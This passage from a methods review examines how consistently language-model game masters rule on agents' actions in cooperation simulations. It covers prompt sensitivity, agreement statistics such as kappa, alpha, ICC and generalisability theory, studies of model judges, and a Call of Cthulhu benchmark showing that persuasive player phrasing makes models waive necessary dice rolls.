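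The result that probably applies best to game masters is that an environment model can shift everyone's scores by 8 or 9 points without changing a clear ranking. The ranking is much less certain to hold in a cooperation simulation. Customer-service tasks have a correct final state, and Chuang and colleagues wrote theirs out in advance, so the simulated world had little to decide. A game master must decide whether Mara's speech has won Tomas over without a written answer to check. The customer also wants the agent to succeed, whereas villagers, merchants and strikers have partly opposed interests and may retaliate. The Concordia entries all ran on the same model, so the gaps between them were probably narrower than those between GPT-5 and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model.

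In *Lost in Simulation*, an ordinary database determined the result of each operation, and the customer model could change only what the agent heard. The paper is therefore evidence about how a game master informs agents, not about how it rules on their actions.

### Wording and meaning

A researcher can also keep the game master's model and change its instructions. These invented pairs apply the earlier distinction between rewording an instruction and changing the situation:

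| First version | Second version | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| "Decide what happens when the character tries this." | "State the result of the character's attempt." | Wording |
| "Consider the state of the world, then the action." | "Consider the action, then the state of the world." | Order |
| "Treat a proposal as accepted unless someone refuses it." | "Treat a proposal as open until someone accepts it." | Meaning: silence counts as agreement only in the first |
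| "Tell each player what they could have seen or heard." | "Tell each player what happened." | Meaning: a secret theft becomes public in the second |
| "Choose the most likely outcome." | "Choose a plausible outcome." | Meaning, though it looks like wording |

The difference between the last two instructions is easy to miss. If Tomas would accept Mara's offer six times in ten, a game master that follows the first has him accept every time, while one that follows the second can have him refuse.

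Changing the meaning of a prompt can have very large effects without being evidence against a simulation. *HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) varied how much authority a human partner has over an AI agent, from none to continuous control, in six kinds of task that include bargaining. Equal partnership raised task scores by up to 36.7 points compared with leaving the agent alone. That gain is not an artefact, because who may ask questions and veto actions is part of the situation under study. The same applies to a game master's instructions about who can block a deal.

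Some rewordings fall between the two. Ye and colleagues presented the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs in three ways: in standard game-theory language, in moral language ("cooperate fairly" or "exploit") and in the language of risk. The risk version describes cooperating as safer but vulnerable, which contradicts the payoffs in the same prompt, where a player who cooperates can end a round with nothing and one who defects always gets at least 1 point. Ye and colleagues class framing as a change relevant to the claim, which seems right, because a player who believes the description is playing a slightly different game.

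### What rewording did to the players

The largest measured effects of changing only the presentation come from the same Prisoner's Dilemma, which Ye and colleagues first reported in May 2026. In live play, the bullet-list persona lowered GPT-5.2's cooperation by 76 points and DeepSeek V3.2's by about 1 point. Reformatting the record of past rounds, for instance as a table or as sentences, had little effect.

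The October follow-up gives full results. This table shows the largest change in cooperation, in percentage points, between any two versions of each part of the prompt. An asterisk marks statistically significant changes.

| Part of the prompt | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the persona | 75.2* | 77.7* | 36.0* | 7.7* |
| Framing of the game | 19.3* | 3.3* | 9.0 | 8.8* |
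| Format of the memory | 6.2* | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

DeepSeek's 1-point difference in the May paper compares only prose and bullets. Writing the persona as a table moved DeepSeek's result by 7.7 points, so testing one alternative wording can make a model look steadier than it is. Thirty runs per version are often too few to confirm a difference as large as Gemini's 13.8 points for memory format, so that difference could still reflect a real effect.

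The bullet list changed the persona's wording slightly as well as its layout. The prose asks the player to adjust its strategy "while staying competitive", but the list makes "Stay strategic and competitive" an order on its own line. The table contains almost exactly the same phrases as the list, yet GPT-5.2 cooperated in 97% of rounds with the table and 23% with the list, so layout must explain most of the effect for that model. For Gemini, the list and the table had nearly identical effects, so the changed phrasing remains a possible cause.

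The program could have contributed too. When it could not read a valid move in a player's reply, even after one retry, it recorded a defection. If one format led to more garbled replies, recorded cooperation would fall even if no player had chosen to defect. These failures were logged, so anyone with the data can check whether this happened.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), by contrast, reports much less change. Its agents play a public-goods game in which they can join a group that punishes members or one that doesn't. The researchers rewrote the rules as a story about a community project, with "investments" for contributions and "Accountable" for the punishing group. Llama 3.3 70B still cooperated at a high rate, while OpenAI's o1-mini contributed somewhat more than before but still tended to defect. The story version was a single run, compared with an average of five runs for the original,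 so the test could have missed a sizeable effect, and o1-mini's increase might be one. The result still supports the modest conclusion that a very large gap between the two models persisted when the story changed.

The two studies are compatible. *Corrupted by Reasoning* tested whether one model still cooperates more than another, while Ye and colleagues measured how much a single model's cooperation rate changes. Rates can shift easily while a large difference between them persists, as with the simulated shops. The studies also used different models.

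Ye and colleagues' results also changed between their two papers. In May, showing GPT-5.2's social-network agents ten posts instead of five significantly strengthened the sorting by opinion, from 0.247 to 0.277, while raising the chance that an agent is active had no significant effect. In October, the number of posts made no difference (0.001), but the chance of being active had a clear effect (0.068). The October analysis used stricter tests, but that doesn't explain the shift, because the estimates also changed. A change in the network, the code or the hosted model could explain it. Whatever the cause, passing one check is a weak reason to stop testing a setting.

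Both sets of experiments changed what the players read, but not a game master's instructions. Earlier warnings about prompt sensitivity didn't test those instructions either. One of them, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Ju, Williams and colleagues, 2024), found that simulations of how opinions spread reacted even to extra blank space in the prompt. Ye and colleagues' list of 13 things to vary in a social simulation doesn't include the model that decides outcomes. Game masters are language models reading instructions, so they are very likely sensitive to wording, but the size of the effect is unknown. A repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can switch from mutual cooperation to mutual defection after a single bad round, while a game master's routine rulings have no comparable tipping point.

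### Building a set of paraphrased prompts

To find out, a researcher needs many wordings of the same game-master instructions. The procedure that Liu and colleagues used for players' behavioural rules adapts fairly easily. They began each rule with an anchor sentence, and every rewrite had to preserve who holds the attitude, what kind of attitude it is and what it is about. They also had a language model paraphrase the wider description of the world while keeping the available actions, numbers and procedures the same.

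For a game-master instruction, the researcher would write down which actions it covers, what standard an action must meet, and what happens when it meets that standard. "Treat a proposal as open until someone accepts it" covers proposals, requires acceptance, and keeps a proposal open until then. A rewrite that says "until the other side seems willing" lowers the standard and must be discarded. The set of rewrites should also include changes of layout and order, since a bullet list affected GPT-5.2's behavior.

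Re-runs with another prompt should also test the position of instructions. Liu and colleagues used a rule telling players to contribute about what they expect others to contribute. Placing it at the end of each player's profile raised the share of decisions to contribute by 12.0 points. Moving it to just after the opening reduced that gain by 7.9 points.

The paraphrases then need checking before anyone sees a cooperation rate. One check is to give pairs of instructions to readers who don't know the hypothesis and ask whether a careful referee could obey one and break the other. Another is to have the game master rule on test cases whose answer the instruction settles. For example, Mara cannot pay 40 coins out of 30, and Tomas has accepted if he says "I accept". If the game master gets these wrong under some wording, that wording is faulty. Test cases with no settled answer, such as a speech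 that may or may not have persuaded someone, must not be used to choose wordings, because that would favor wordings that happen to agree and hide the sensitivity the researcher is looking for. Counting how often the program fails to read the game master's output under each wording is also useful.

Comparing two prompts by their average errors can hide a difference between them. Ju and colleagues measured sensitivity as the difference between two prompts' average errors against a standard mathematical model of opinion change. If one prompt pushes every opinion up by 0.1 and another pushes every opinion down by 0.1, their average errors are equal and the sensitivity is zero, although the two simulations drift apart. Comparing the rulings or cooperation rates directly avoids this.

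Some of the spread between wordings is always luck. With $n$ runs per wording, the true variance due to wording is roughly

$$\sigma_w^2 \approx \mathrm{Var}(\text{observed wording averages}) - \frac{s^2}{n}$$

where $s^2$ is the variance between runs of the same wording. Take ten wordings with 30 yes-or-no runs each and a rate near 50%. Even if wording had no effect at all, the ten averages would scatter with a standard deviation of about 9 points. If the observed scatter is 12 points, the part due to wording is about 8.

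The same caution applies to a finding by Liu and colleagues, who tested 26 wordings of a rule that makes players dislike earning less than others. Half of the wordings moved contributions in the opposite direction to the one predicted. But the rule's average effect was close to zero (0.4 points, with a standard error of 1.7), and if a rule had no effect under any wording, about half of the estimates would go the wrong way by chance. The individual estimates ranged widely, so real reversals are quite possible, but the fraction alone doesn't prove them.

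For a contrast between two agents, both should play under the same wordings, so that a wording that is simply stricter cancels out. What remains is the variation of the contrast itself from wording to wording, with standard deviation $\sigma_c$. If each agent gets $N$ yes-or-no runs, divided evenly among $W$ wordings, and the rates are near 50%, the standard error of the average contrast is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_c^2}{W} + \frac{2 \times 0.25}{N}}$$

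Suppose $\sigma_c$ is 8 points and $N$ is 200. With 20 wordings the standard error is 5.3 points, with four it is 6.4, and with one it is 9.4. A study with one wording would report 5.0, because the first term can't be estimated from a single wording. For the same total number of runs, many wordings with a few runs each therefore give a better estimate than a few wordings with many runs each. The exception is when the researcher wants to know which wording breaks the result, since that takes enough runs on each one.

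The number of wordings needed depends on the instruction. Liu and colleagues set a target of one-tenth of the baseline's standard deviation for the uncertainty due to wording, then checked how many of their 26 wordings each rule needed to meet it. Two rules needed fewer than half, and two needed nearly all. Because DeepSeek and GPT-5.2 reacted so differently to the same change of format, a set of wordings that is sufficient for one game-master model would need to be tested again on the next.

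## How agreement between adjudicators is measured

If two game masters rule on the same actions and 12% of the outcomes differ, their *percent agreement* is 88%. This is the right figure when the outcomes themselves matter, because it counts every changed outcome, whatever the reason for the change. But it doesn't correct for agreement expected by chance. Two adjudicators that pass almost every action will agree almost all the time, even if the few actions they fail are quite different.

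### Cohen's kappa

Suppose two lenient game masters rule on the same 100 actions. Both pass 84 of them, both fail 4, and each passes 6 that the other fails. Agreement is 88%, and each passes 90 actions in total.

Now suppose that each had ignored the actions and passed 90% of them at random. Both would pass 81% and both would fail 1%, so they would still agree on 82% by luck. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with this chance agreement $p_e$:

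$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.88 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} = 0.33$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The value is low here because the game masters rarely agree about failures. They agreed on only four of the 16 actions that at least one of them ruled a failure. This matters if a finding depends on blocked actions, such as a theft that fails because the lock on the chest holds.

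Kappa depends on the pass rate as well as on how often the adjudicators agree. If the game masters had both passed 44 actions, both failed 44 and disagreed on 12, with each passing six that the other failed, agreement would still be 88% but kappa would be 0.76. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a test of models that judge AI agents' use of tools, reports a pair of judges with 87.9% agreement and a kappa of 0.61. If two scenarios have very different pass rates, a higher kappa in one therefore doesn't show that the game masters were more consistent there.

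Kappa can't distinguish good judges from bad ones when every reference answer is the same. Norman and colleagues found that the standard loader for one of their benchmarks always put the correct answer in position A. Every judge, however good, gets a kappa of exactly 0 on such data, because its agreement with the answer key equals the agreement expected by chance. When the positions were randomized, the kappas were between 0.62 and 0.90. Kappa would also be 0 in a simulation where the reference rulings pass every action.

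Kappa also doesn't show the direction of disagreement. If the same game master passes all 12 of the actions they split on, one passes 96 actions and the other 84. Agreement stays at 88% and kappa changes only slightly, to 0.36, although the pass rates differ by 12 points. In *ARE-bench* (2026), two judge models agreed on 92.8% of 9,874 pass-or-fail verdicts, with a kappa of 0.72, and their disagreements mostly went in one direction. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, recommend publishing the two-by-two table of counts because no single symmetric coefficient can show which judge is stricter.

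They also warn against false corroboration. On pass-or-fail data, Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's correlations, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient all have the same value, so reporting several of them adds no evidence beyond reporting one.

A hundred actions are also too few to estimate kappa precisely. In the worked example, the 95% interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.62, and it would be wider if the actions came from only a few games.

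### More adjudicators and graded rulings

Kappa compares two adjudicators who give unordered verdicts. Krippendorff's alpha, the measure behind the repeat-run figures for language-model judges earlier, takes any number of adjudicators and tolerates missing rulings. It compares the observed disagreement $D_o$ with the disagreement $D_e$ that would arise if all the verdicts were pooled and dealt out at random:

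$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

For the two lenient game masters, alpha is 0.34, almost the same as kappa. Alpha's main advantage is that the researcher can decide how much each kind of disagreement counts. If rulings can be "succeeds", "partly succeeds" or "fails", the researcher can count a disagreement between "succeeds" and "fails" as worse than one between adjacent rulings, which plain kappa doesn't allow.

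A single alpha for several adjudicators can hide a pair that agrees less than the others. *RECOM* (2026) had three models score 10,000 answers for faithfulness to their sources. Alpha was 0.853, above the usual threshold of 0.80, but kappas weighted by the size of each disagreement ranged from 0.796 to 0.880 across the individual pairs.

For numerical rulings, such as a 60% chance of success, the usual measure is the *intraclass correlation* (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the actions. Suppose the chances one game master assigns vary between actions with a standard deviation of 15 points, and a second game master always assigns 20 points less. Their ordinary correlation is 1, because their scores differ by a constant. The ICC for *absolute agreement* is 0.53, because it counts the difference in leniency as error, while the ICC for *consistency*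 ignores that difference and is 1.

Another version gives the reliability of an average over several raters, which is always at least as high as that of a single rater. In Tiwari (2026), *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, nine people scored the same 300 answers, and the ICC of their average was 0.996, which corresponds to about 0.965 for one person working alone. If a study uses one model as the game master, the reliability of a five-model panel is the wrong figure to report.

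| Measure | What it corrects for | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Nothing | Counting how many outcomes a swap changes |
| Cohen's kappa | Agreement expected from the two adjudicators' own pass rates | Two adjudicators with unordered verdicts |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Agreement expected from the pooled verdicts | Several adjudicators, missing rulings or ordered verdicts |
| Intraclass correlation | How much the actions themselves differ | Numerical rulings, such as chances of success |

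Dice hide many disagreements between game masters, as in the replay described earlier. To measure how similar the game masters' judgement is, a researcher should compute the ICC on the chances of success they assigned before the roll.

### Ties, refusals and scales

A game master doesn't always give a clear pass or fail. Tomas may say that he will think about it, the model may refuse to rule, or the program may fail to read the model's output. Rao and Callison-Burch audited 24 papers on language-model judges and found that researchers handled such cases in different ways and almost never reported their method as a deliberate choice.

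They show the effect with an invented table of 100 items, where a human and a judge can each answer yes, no or "cannot assess". They agree on 30 yeses, 20 noes and 10 "cannot assess". The same answers give three different results:

| Treatment of "cannot assess" | Items counted | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the item | 70 | 71.4% | 0.42 |
| Count it as no | 100 | 70.0% | 0.39 |
| Keep it as a third answer | 100 | 60.0% | 0.37 |

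Each way of treating a third answer measures a different kind of agreement. If that answer is a proposal left open, dropping it measures how well two game masters agree when both reach a decision. Counting it as a refusal measures whether they agree that a deal was made, which is the right measure if the finding is about how many coins reach the defence fund. Keeping it separate also measures whether they agree on why there was no deal.

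The treatment of ties can change the measured agreement substantially. In *MindTailor* (2026), three judge models compared pairs of answers. Any two of them agreed on 66% to 76% of the comparisons when a tie counted as a verdict, and on 82% to 91% after excluding comparisons that either judge called a tie.

Ties probably also explain much of the gap between raw agreement and kappa that Norman and colleagues found when they compared 21 judge models with human labels on MT-Bench. Raw agreement was 79% to 85%, and kappa was 0.38 to 0.51. They attribute this gap of 34 to 41 points to chance agreement, which they put at about one third, but 85% agreement at that chance level would give a kappa of 0.78. Their raw agreement leaves out every item that people had called a tie, while their kappa apparently includes them. At the same chance level, a kappa of 0.48 would correspond to raw agreement of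 about 65%, close to the 66% at the bottom of *MindTailor*'s range with ties included. Roughly half of the gap therefore seems to come from ties and half from chance.

Dropping refusals and unreadable outputs is only safe if they occur at random, and they often don't. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark 210 short answers to 15 questions. The program could not read 30 of the outputs, and all 30 came from three questions, including every output for two of them. In a simulation, the unreadable rulings might similarly all be about threats or strikes, and agreement would then be measured only on the milder parts of the game.

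Measured agreement also depends on the scale. The judges in *AgentJudgeBench* could answer 0, 0.5 or 1. When the researchers converted each 0.5 to a 0 or 1, the new ranking of the judges was unrelated to the old one, with a rank correlation of 0.03. Much of this change comes from their conversion rule, which counted every 0.5 as correct. GPT-5.4, which answered 0.5 in 28.2% of cases, gained 11.9 points from the rule. A game master that often ruled "partly succeeds" could gain in the same way if a researcher rounded those rulings towards the reference.

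Pooling different kinds of ruling can also make a game master look more reliable than it is. Rao and Callison-Burch describe an easy criterion with a kappa of 0.9 that 80% of items meet, and a hard one with a kappa of 0.2 that 5% meet. The two kappas average 0.55, but pooling all the decisions gives a kappa above 0.8, partly because the judge raises its score just by passing more items on the common criterion than on the rare one. Similarly, pooling in checks on whether Mara has 30 coins could hide poor agreement on whether she persuaded Tomas.

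### Generalisability theory

The coefficients described so far reduce disagreement to one number, which doesn't show whether the game masters differ in leniency, favour different actions, or contradict themselves. *Generalisability theory*, which educational researchers developed for tests marked by several people, estimates how much each of these contributes to the disagreement.

*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) describes the theory's two steps. A *G study* has several raters score the same items and estimates how much of the variance comes from each source. A *D study* uses those estimates to predict how reliable other designs would be, such as ones with more raters or repeats. Song and colleagues applied the theory to 120 exam essays in Chinese, marked by two people and seven models, and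 found the human scores more reliable overall.

For rulings, the variance has four parts:

- $\sigma^2_a$, the differences between actions, which the study is trying to detect;
- $\sigma^2_g$, the differences in overall leniency between game masters;
- $\sigma^2_{ag}$, the interaction, where game masters disagree about particular actions;
- $\sigma^2_r$, the run noise, where one game master rules differently on a repeat.

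The interaction and the run noise can be estimated separately only if each game master rules at least twice on the same actions.

If $n_g$ game masters each rule $n_r$ times and the researcher averages the rulings, the *dependability* of the average is

$$\Phi = \frac{\sigma^2_a}{\sigma^2_a + \dfrac{\sigma^2_g}{n_g} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{ag}}{n_g} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_r}{n_g n_r}}$$

Suppose that the four shares are 0.50, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.20. One game master run once has a dependability of 0.50. Running it ten times shrinks only the run noise, from 0.20 to 0.02:

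$$\Phi = \frac{0.50}{0.50 + 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.02} = 0.61$$

Even infinitely many repeats would only reach 0.625. Five different game masters, each run once, shrink all three sources of error:

$$\Phi = \frac{0.50}{0.50 + 0.02 + 0.04 + 0.04} = 0.83$$

Half as many calls therefore give a much more dependable result, provided the five game masters are a fair sample of those the researcher would accept. The admissible set described earlier should supply such a sample.

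Researchers often care only about a comparison, such as which of two actions is more likely to succeed under the same game masters. Differences in leniency between game masters then cancel, so $\sigma^2_g$ drops out of the formula. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, reports both versions and calls the one for comparisons the *generalizability coefficient*. In the example, it is 0.56 for one run, 0.69 for ten runs of the same game master and 0.86 for five game masters. The same method works for comparing two player agents, with agents in place of actions.

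*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applied the same approach to a safety benchmark, with three judge models rating 141 responses. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the benchmark's average score, and disagreement between judges about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Run noise contributed less than 0.5% because it had already averaged out over the responses. Adding more responses would not have removed the effect of the judge. Messing projected that three judges and three wordings would halve the standard error at nine times the cost of the original design, while increasing to five wordings and eight repeats would cost 120 times as much as the original and reduce the error by only another 5%. The 43.8% figure is imprecise because three judges are very few for estimating how much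 judges vary in general.

Dependability also varies with the actions the researcher chose. If the actions in the example were more alike, with $\sigma^2_a$ at 0.25 instead of 0.50, the dependability of a single ruling would fall from 0.50 to 0.33, even with the same game masters. Zhu showed this effect with a related coefficient, which measures how consistently the items on a checklist rank the answers. A simulated judge with a fixed error rate of 4.72% scored anywhere from 0.01 to 0.68, depending only on how much the answers differed in quality. On the real answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.5223 and a judge that made no errors scored 0.5231, so the score of 0.52 reflects the set of answers, not the model's reliability.

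Published shares of variance are not always the variance components that the formula needs. In Epstein's decomposition, differences between actions account for 34% of the variance, but with four rulings per action, they would account for about 25% even if the rulings were pure noise.

### Twelve models marking essays

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) is the most complete example of this kind of analysis, and it treats language models as exam markers. Twelve models from four providers marked 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Eleven of them also marked 1,400 English essays that two trained people had each scored. Each model marked every essay three times at temperature 0.7. The study used more than 110,000 calls, which cost about $460.

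Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data, and reports the predictions that failed. However, the evidence that the plan preceded the data comes from Sunkavalli's own version-control system, because the frozen plan went to a public archive only after data collection.

For the Portuguese essays, the variance in scores divides as follows:

| Source of variance | Share |
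|---|---|
| Essay | 56.7% |
| Essay question | 3.5% |
| Model's overall severity | 16.7% |
| Model and essay question together | 1.0% |
| Model and essay together | 14.3% |
| Run noise | 7.8% |

When the essay and its question are the thing being measured, the dependability formula gives 0.60 for one model run once, 0.65 for the same model run ten times and 0.88 for five models run once each. Sunkavalli also reports a figure for each model that counts only the variation between its own runs as error. By that measure, nine of the twelve models reach 0.80 with one run and the other three with two. Both calculations use the same scores, but the second gives higher figures because it leaves out all disagreement between models.

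The most severe of the twelve models scored the essays 189 points below the human marks on average, and the most lenient scored them 30 points above, a spread of 219 points. All twelve correlated with the human marks about equally well, between 0.47 and 0.56, so the correlations did not reflect that spread. On the English essays, the models' average scores differed by 15% to 33% of the scale, while the two trained people differed by about 1%.

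A constant difference in severity would cancel out when two agents are compared, but severity was not always constant. On two of the four sets of English essays, all eleven models were harsher on good essays than on weak ones. This did not hold on a third set, and the fourth showed the reverse. A game master with the first pattern would shrink the measured gap between a skilled negotiator and a clumsy one, even if it ranked them correctly.

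Sunkavalli then tested the effect of temperature. Setting it to zero removed at least 38% of the run noise in every model and all of it in one. But average severity moved by no more than 9 points in 1,000 for any of the 11 models tested. A model that marked 150 points too low at temperature 0.7 still did so at zero, though more consistently.

Changing a model's version changed how severely it marked. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and the severity in every pair differed by more than chance would explain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite marked 125 points higher than Nova Lite. The smallest shift was 19 points. Sunkavalli had predicted that such shifts would leave agreement with the human marks unchanged, but agreement changed in four of the five pairs. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions would have had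 at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger shifts, while the smallest needed about 100 essays. One provider also withdrew a model partway through the study. All the models ran on one hosting platform, so a shift could come from the platform's software as well as from the model.

The ranking of the models stayed fairly stable when the Portuguese marking instructions were reworded, but not when the English ones were. The rank correlation between the two English versions was only 0.56. This is another reason to treat a game master's model and prompt as a single unit.

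### Repeatable and wrong

Reliability is how far repeated or parallel rulings agree with each other, and validity is how far they are right by a standard outside the adjudicator. Norman and colleagues' 21 judges show how far apart the two can be. On JudgeBench, where the answers are objectively right or wrong, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 3.1 Pro were almost equally repeatable:

| Judge | Agreement with itself (alpha) | Agreement with the correct answers (kappa) | Verdicts that changed when the answers swapped places |
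|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.978 | 0.841 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.974 | 0.875 | 2.2% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.979 | 0.289 | 36.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.892 | 0.283 | 25.3% |

Repeatability alone would have given no reason to choose Gemini 3.1 Pro over Qwen 3 8B as a judge, even though Qwen's verdicts depended on the order of the answers in more than a third of cases.

A judge's results on one task are also a poor guide to its results on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of the 21 judges on MT-Bench, which measures agreement with people's preferences, and 20th on JudgeBench. The differences on MT-Bench were small, so ranks there could easily change, but that probably doesn't fully explain a fall to second from last. The strongest judges were much better than the weakest, so the results don't show that every judge is unreliable. The models date from April 2026 or earlier. Norman and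 colleagues wrote down their seven hypotheses before testing the newest models but did not register them publicly.

Tiwari also found that models can score consistently without agreeing with human raters. Two small open models scored each of the 300 answers three times. Llama 3 8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for 92.3%. Their correlations with the average human score were only 0.275 and 0.340, and Llama 3 8B scored the answers 23 points too high on a 100-point scale. The nine human raters agreed closely with one another, so disagreement among them cannot explain the gap between their scores and the models'.

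Using several game masters solves only part of this problem. The dependability formula counts a mistake as error only if the game masters differ about it. A mistake they all make about an action is counted as a real property of the action and raises the score. On the Portuguese essays, 11 of the 12 models marked lower than the human reference, and averaging all 12 would still give marks about 88 points below it. That reference came from practice websites with unnamed markers, so it may be too generous. But on the English essays, all 11 models marked more severely than the two trained people on all four sets.

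Correcting such a bias requires some rulings from outside the models. Sunkavalli tested this by applying a fixed adjustment to each model's scores, based on 100 essays with human marks. The typical error on other essays fell from 191 points to 160, and an adjustment based on only ten essays reduced it to 167. The remaining error came from the models' disagreements with the human marks about particular essays, which a fixed adjustment cannot correct.

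## How language-model rulings compare with those of human game masters

Experienced human game masters are an obvious source of rulings from outside the models. A direct comparison would have people and models rule on the same attempted actions without seeing each other's answers, then count how often they agree. A non-exhaustive search found no such study. The closest match is a test built on *Call of Cthulhu*, a tabletop game of investigation and horror in which the game master is called the Keeper.

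### Does this action need a roll?

A Keeper, the game master in Call of Cthulhu, first decides whether an action needs a dice roll. The player rolls if the action is uncertain and failure would have consequences, while a routine action simply works. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on this decision with CoC-Seduce, a set of 5,376 short written actions, of which 4,608 require a roll and 768 do not.

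Each model read a description of the situation, which its instructions told it to treat as objective reality, and then the player's own words. Every situation appears four times with different words from the player. In one, rain has made the roof tiles slick, and a wide gap over a rocky courtyard separates the player from a balcony. The player says one of four things:

- **Plain statement:** they take a running start and try to jump.
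- **Claimed expertise:** they are an imperial scout, used to rooftop chases, and can clear it easily.
- **False reasoning:** the surface tension of the rain will let them push off twice as far.
- **Assumed success:** they run and leap across successfully.

The jump is equally dangerous in all four versions, so the player should have to roll every time. This table shows how often a selection of the models waived a necessary roll, in per cent:

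| Model | Plain statement | Claimed expertise | False reasoning | Assumed success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3 | 19.0 | 43.1 | 14.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.7 | 5.2 | 19.5 | 6.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7 | 18.9 | 11.3 | 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 9.4 | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.7 | 5.6 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Average of all 22 models | 3.6 | 9.6 | 17.1 | 6.8 |

Across all actions, including those that need no roll, error rates ranged from 2.47% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 18.17% for GPT-5.4. Newer models were not reliably better. GPT-5.4 made more errors than the older GPT-5 (14.34%), while GPT-5.5 made fewer than either (7.18%). The story's setting mattered much less than the phrasing, with average error rates between 8.4% and 10.4% across four settings from ancient China to a modern city.

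For a cooperation study, the differences between models are more worrying than the average. Suppose agent A backs up its actions with impressive but irrelevant reasons, and agent B just states what it tries to do. Under GPT-5.4, A would skip a necessary roll 35 percentage points more often than B. Under DeepSeek-V3.2, the gap would be about 2 points. Replacing GPT-5.4 with DeepSeek-V3.2 could therefore remove most of A's lead, even though neither agent had changed. This kind of interaction between agent and game master can reverse a contrast between agents.

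Chen and colleagues conclude that the models lean towards leniency. On average, the models waived 9.26% of necessary rolls but demanded an unnecessary one only 0.08% of the time (14 of almost 17,000 verdicts). The evidence for a general lean is weaker than these figures suggest, because the instructions for writing the no-roll actions ruled out any obstacle, adversary or hazard, which made those actions trivially easy. An over-strict game master would demand rolls for slightly risky actions that don't need them, and the set contains no such actions.

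The answer form also doesn't record whether an action succeeded or failed when a model waived the roll. Models were supposed to skip the dice if an action was routine, and so succeeds, or impossible, and so fails. A model might read the claim about surface tension, decide that the jump can't work, and answer "no roll", which the test would count as the same error as a free success. This seems most likely with false reasoning, which also produced the most errors. Every model wrote a short reason for its verdict, so someone with the data could separate the two cases, but the published rates combine them.

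The overall error rates also depend on the mix of actions. Six in every seven need a roll, so always calling for one would be wrong only 14.3% of the time. A Keeper who did this would be useless, but would have a lower error rate than four of the 22 models, including GPT-5.4.

Chen and colleagues found no consistent pattern of models being easier to fool with text from their own family, which is reassuring for simulations that use the same family as players and game master. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote the test items. After allowing for how hard each writer's items were and how robust each family was, GPT and Gemini models made about 11% more errors than expected on their own family's text, and Claude models made 12% fewer.

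Each model ruled once on each action, at its provider's default settings. Some of the errors therefore come from random variation between runs, but nobody can tell how many without repeating the rulings.

### Where the human answers came from

The three models were told to write either situations that must involve risk or situations with none, so the instructions fixed each answer in advance and no human Keeper ruled on these actions from scratch. A long-time player and a Keeper who had run more than five campaigns checked the items and corrected some of them. A second Keeper independently reviewed all of them, and a third checked a random tenth. Chen and colleagues kept only situations on which several Keepers agreed that a roll was necessary.

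The review was careful for a test of rule-following, and it makes most of the answers hard to dispute. But confirming an answer is easier than producing one, and reviewers may accept a proposed answer that they would not have chosen themselves. Chen and colleagues also do not report how often the reviewers agreed before corrections.

There is therefore no human error rate to compare with the models'. On plainly worded actions, the average model was wrong 3.6% of the time. That is about as good as a person if a Keeper ruling blind would depart from the agreed answer about 3% of the time, but much worse if the Keeper would do so 0.5% of the time. The study also didn't measure how phrasing affects human Keepers. A confident speech about surface tension might sway some of them too.

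One result suggests that the standard was firmer for some items than for others. Models made errors on 17.0% of the items Gemini wrote and 2.1% of the items GPT wrote. The gap appeared even for plainly worded actions, where models waived 6.7% of necessary rolls on Gemini's items and 0.3% on GPT's. Gemini may have written situations that are harder, or ones where the need for a roll is more debatable. Blind human rulings would show which, because people would disagree about the debatable ones.

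### The missing social actions

CoC-Seduce, the best available comparison with human judgement, covers 16 skills, such as climbing, picking locks, first aid and listening at doors. Chen and colleagues deliberately left out Persuade, Fast Talk and Intimidate because human Keepers rule on these very differently depending on the other character's personality and the pace of the drama. They don't measure how much the rulings vary, but their reason is plausible. The comparison therefore doesn't cover the actions most important to a cooperation simulation, such as the merchants bargaining in the Concordia Contest, the workers recruiting one another for a strike, or Mara trying to talk Tomas into an alliance.

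The phrasing result doesn't apply straightforwardly to social actions either. On a wet roof, the player's explanation doesn't change how dangerous the jump is, so any effect it has on the ruling is an error. In a negotiation, the player acts by speaking, so a better argument from Mara should make Tomas more likely to agree. A game master may respond to the quality of her argument or just to its confident tone, and a test can distinguish the two only if someone has judged the quality independently.

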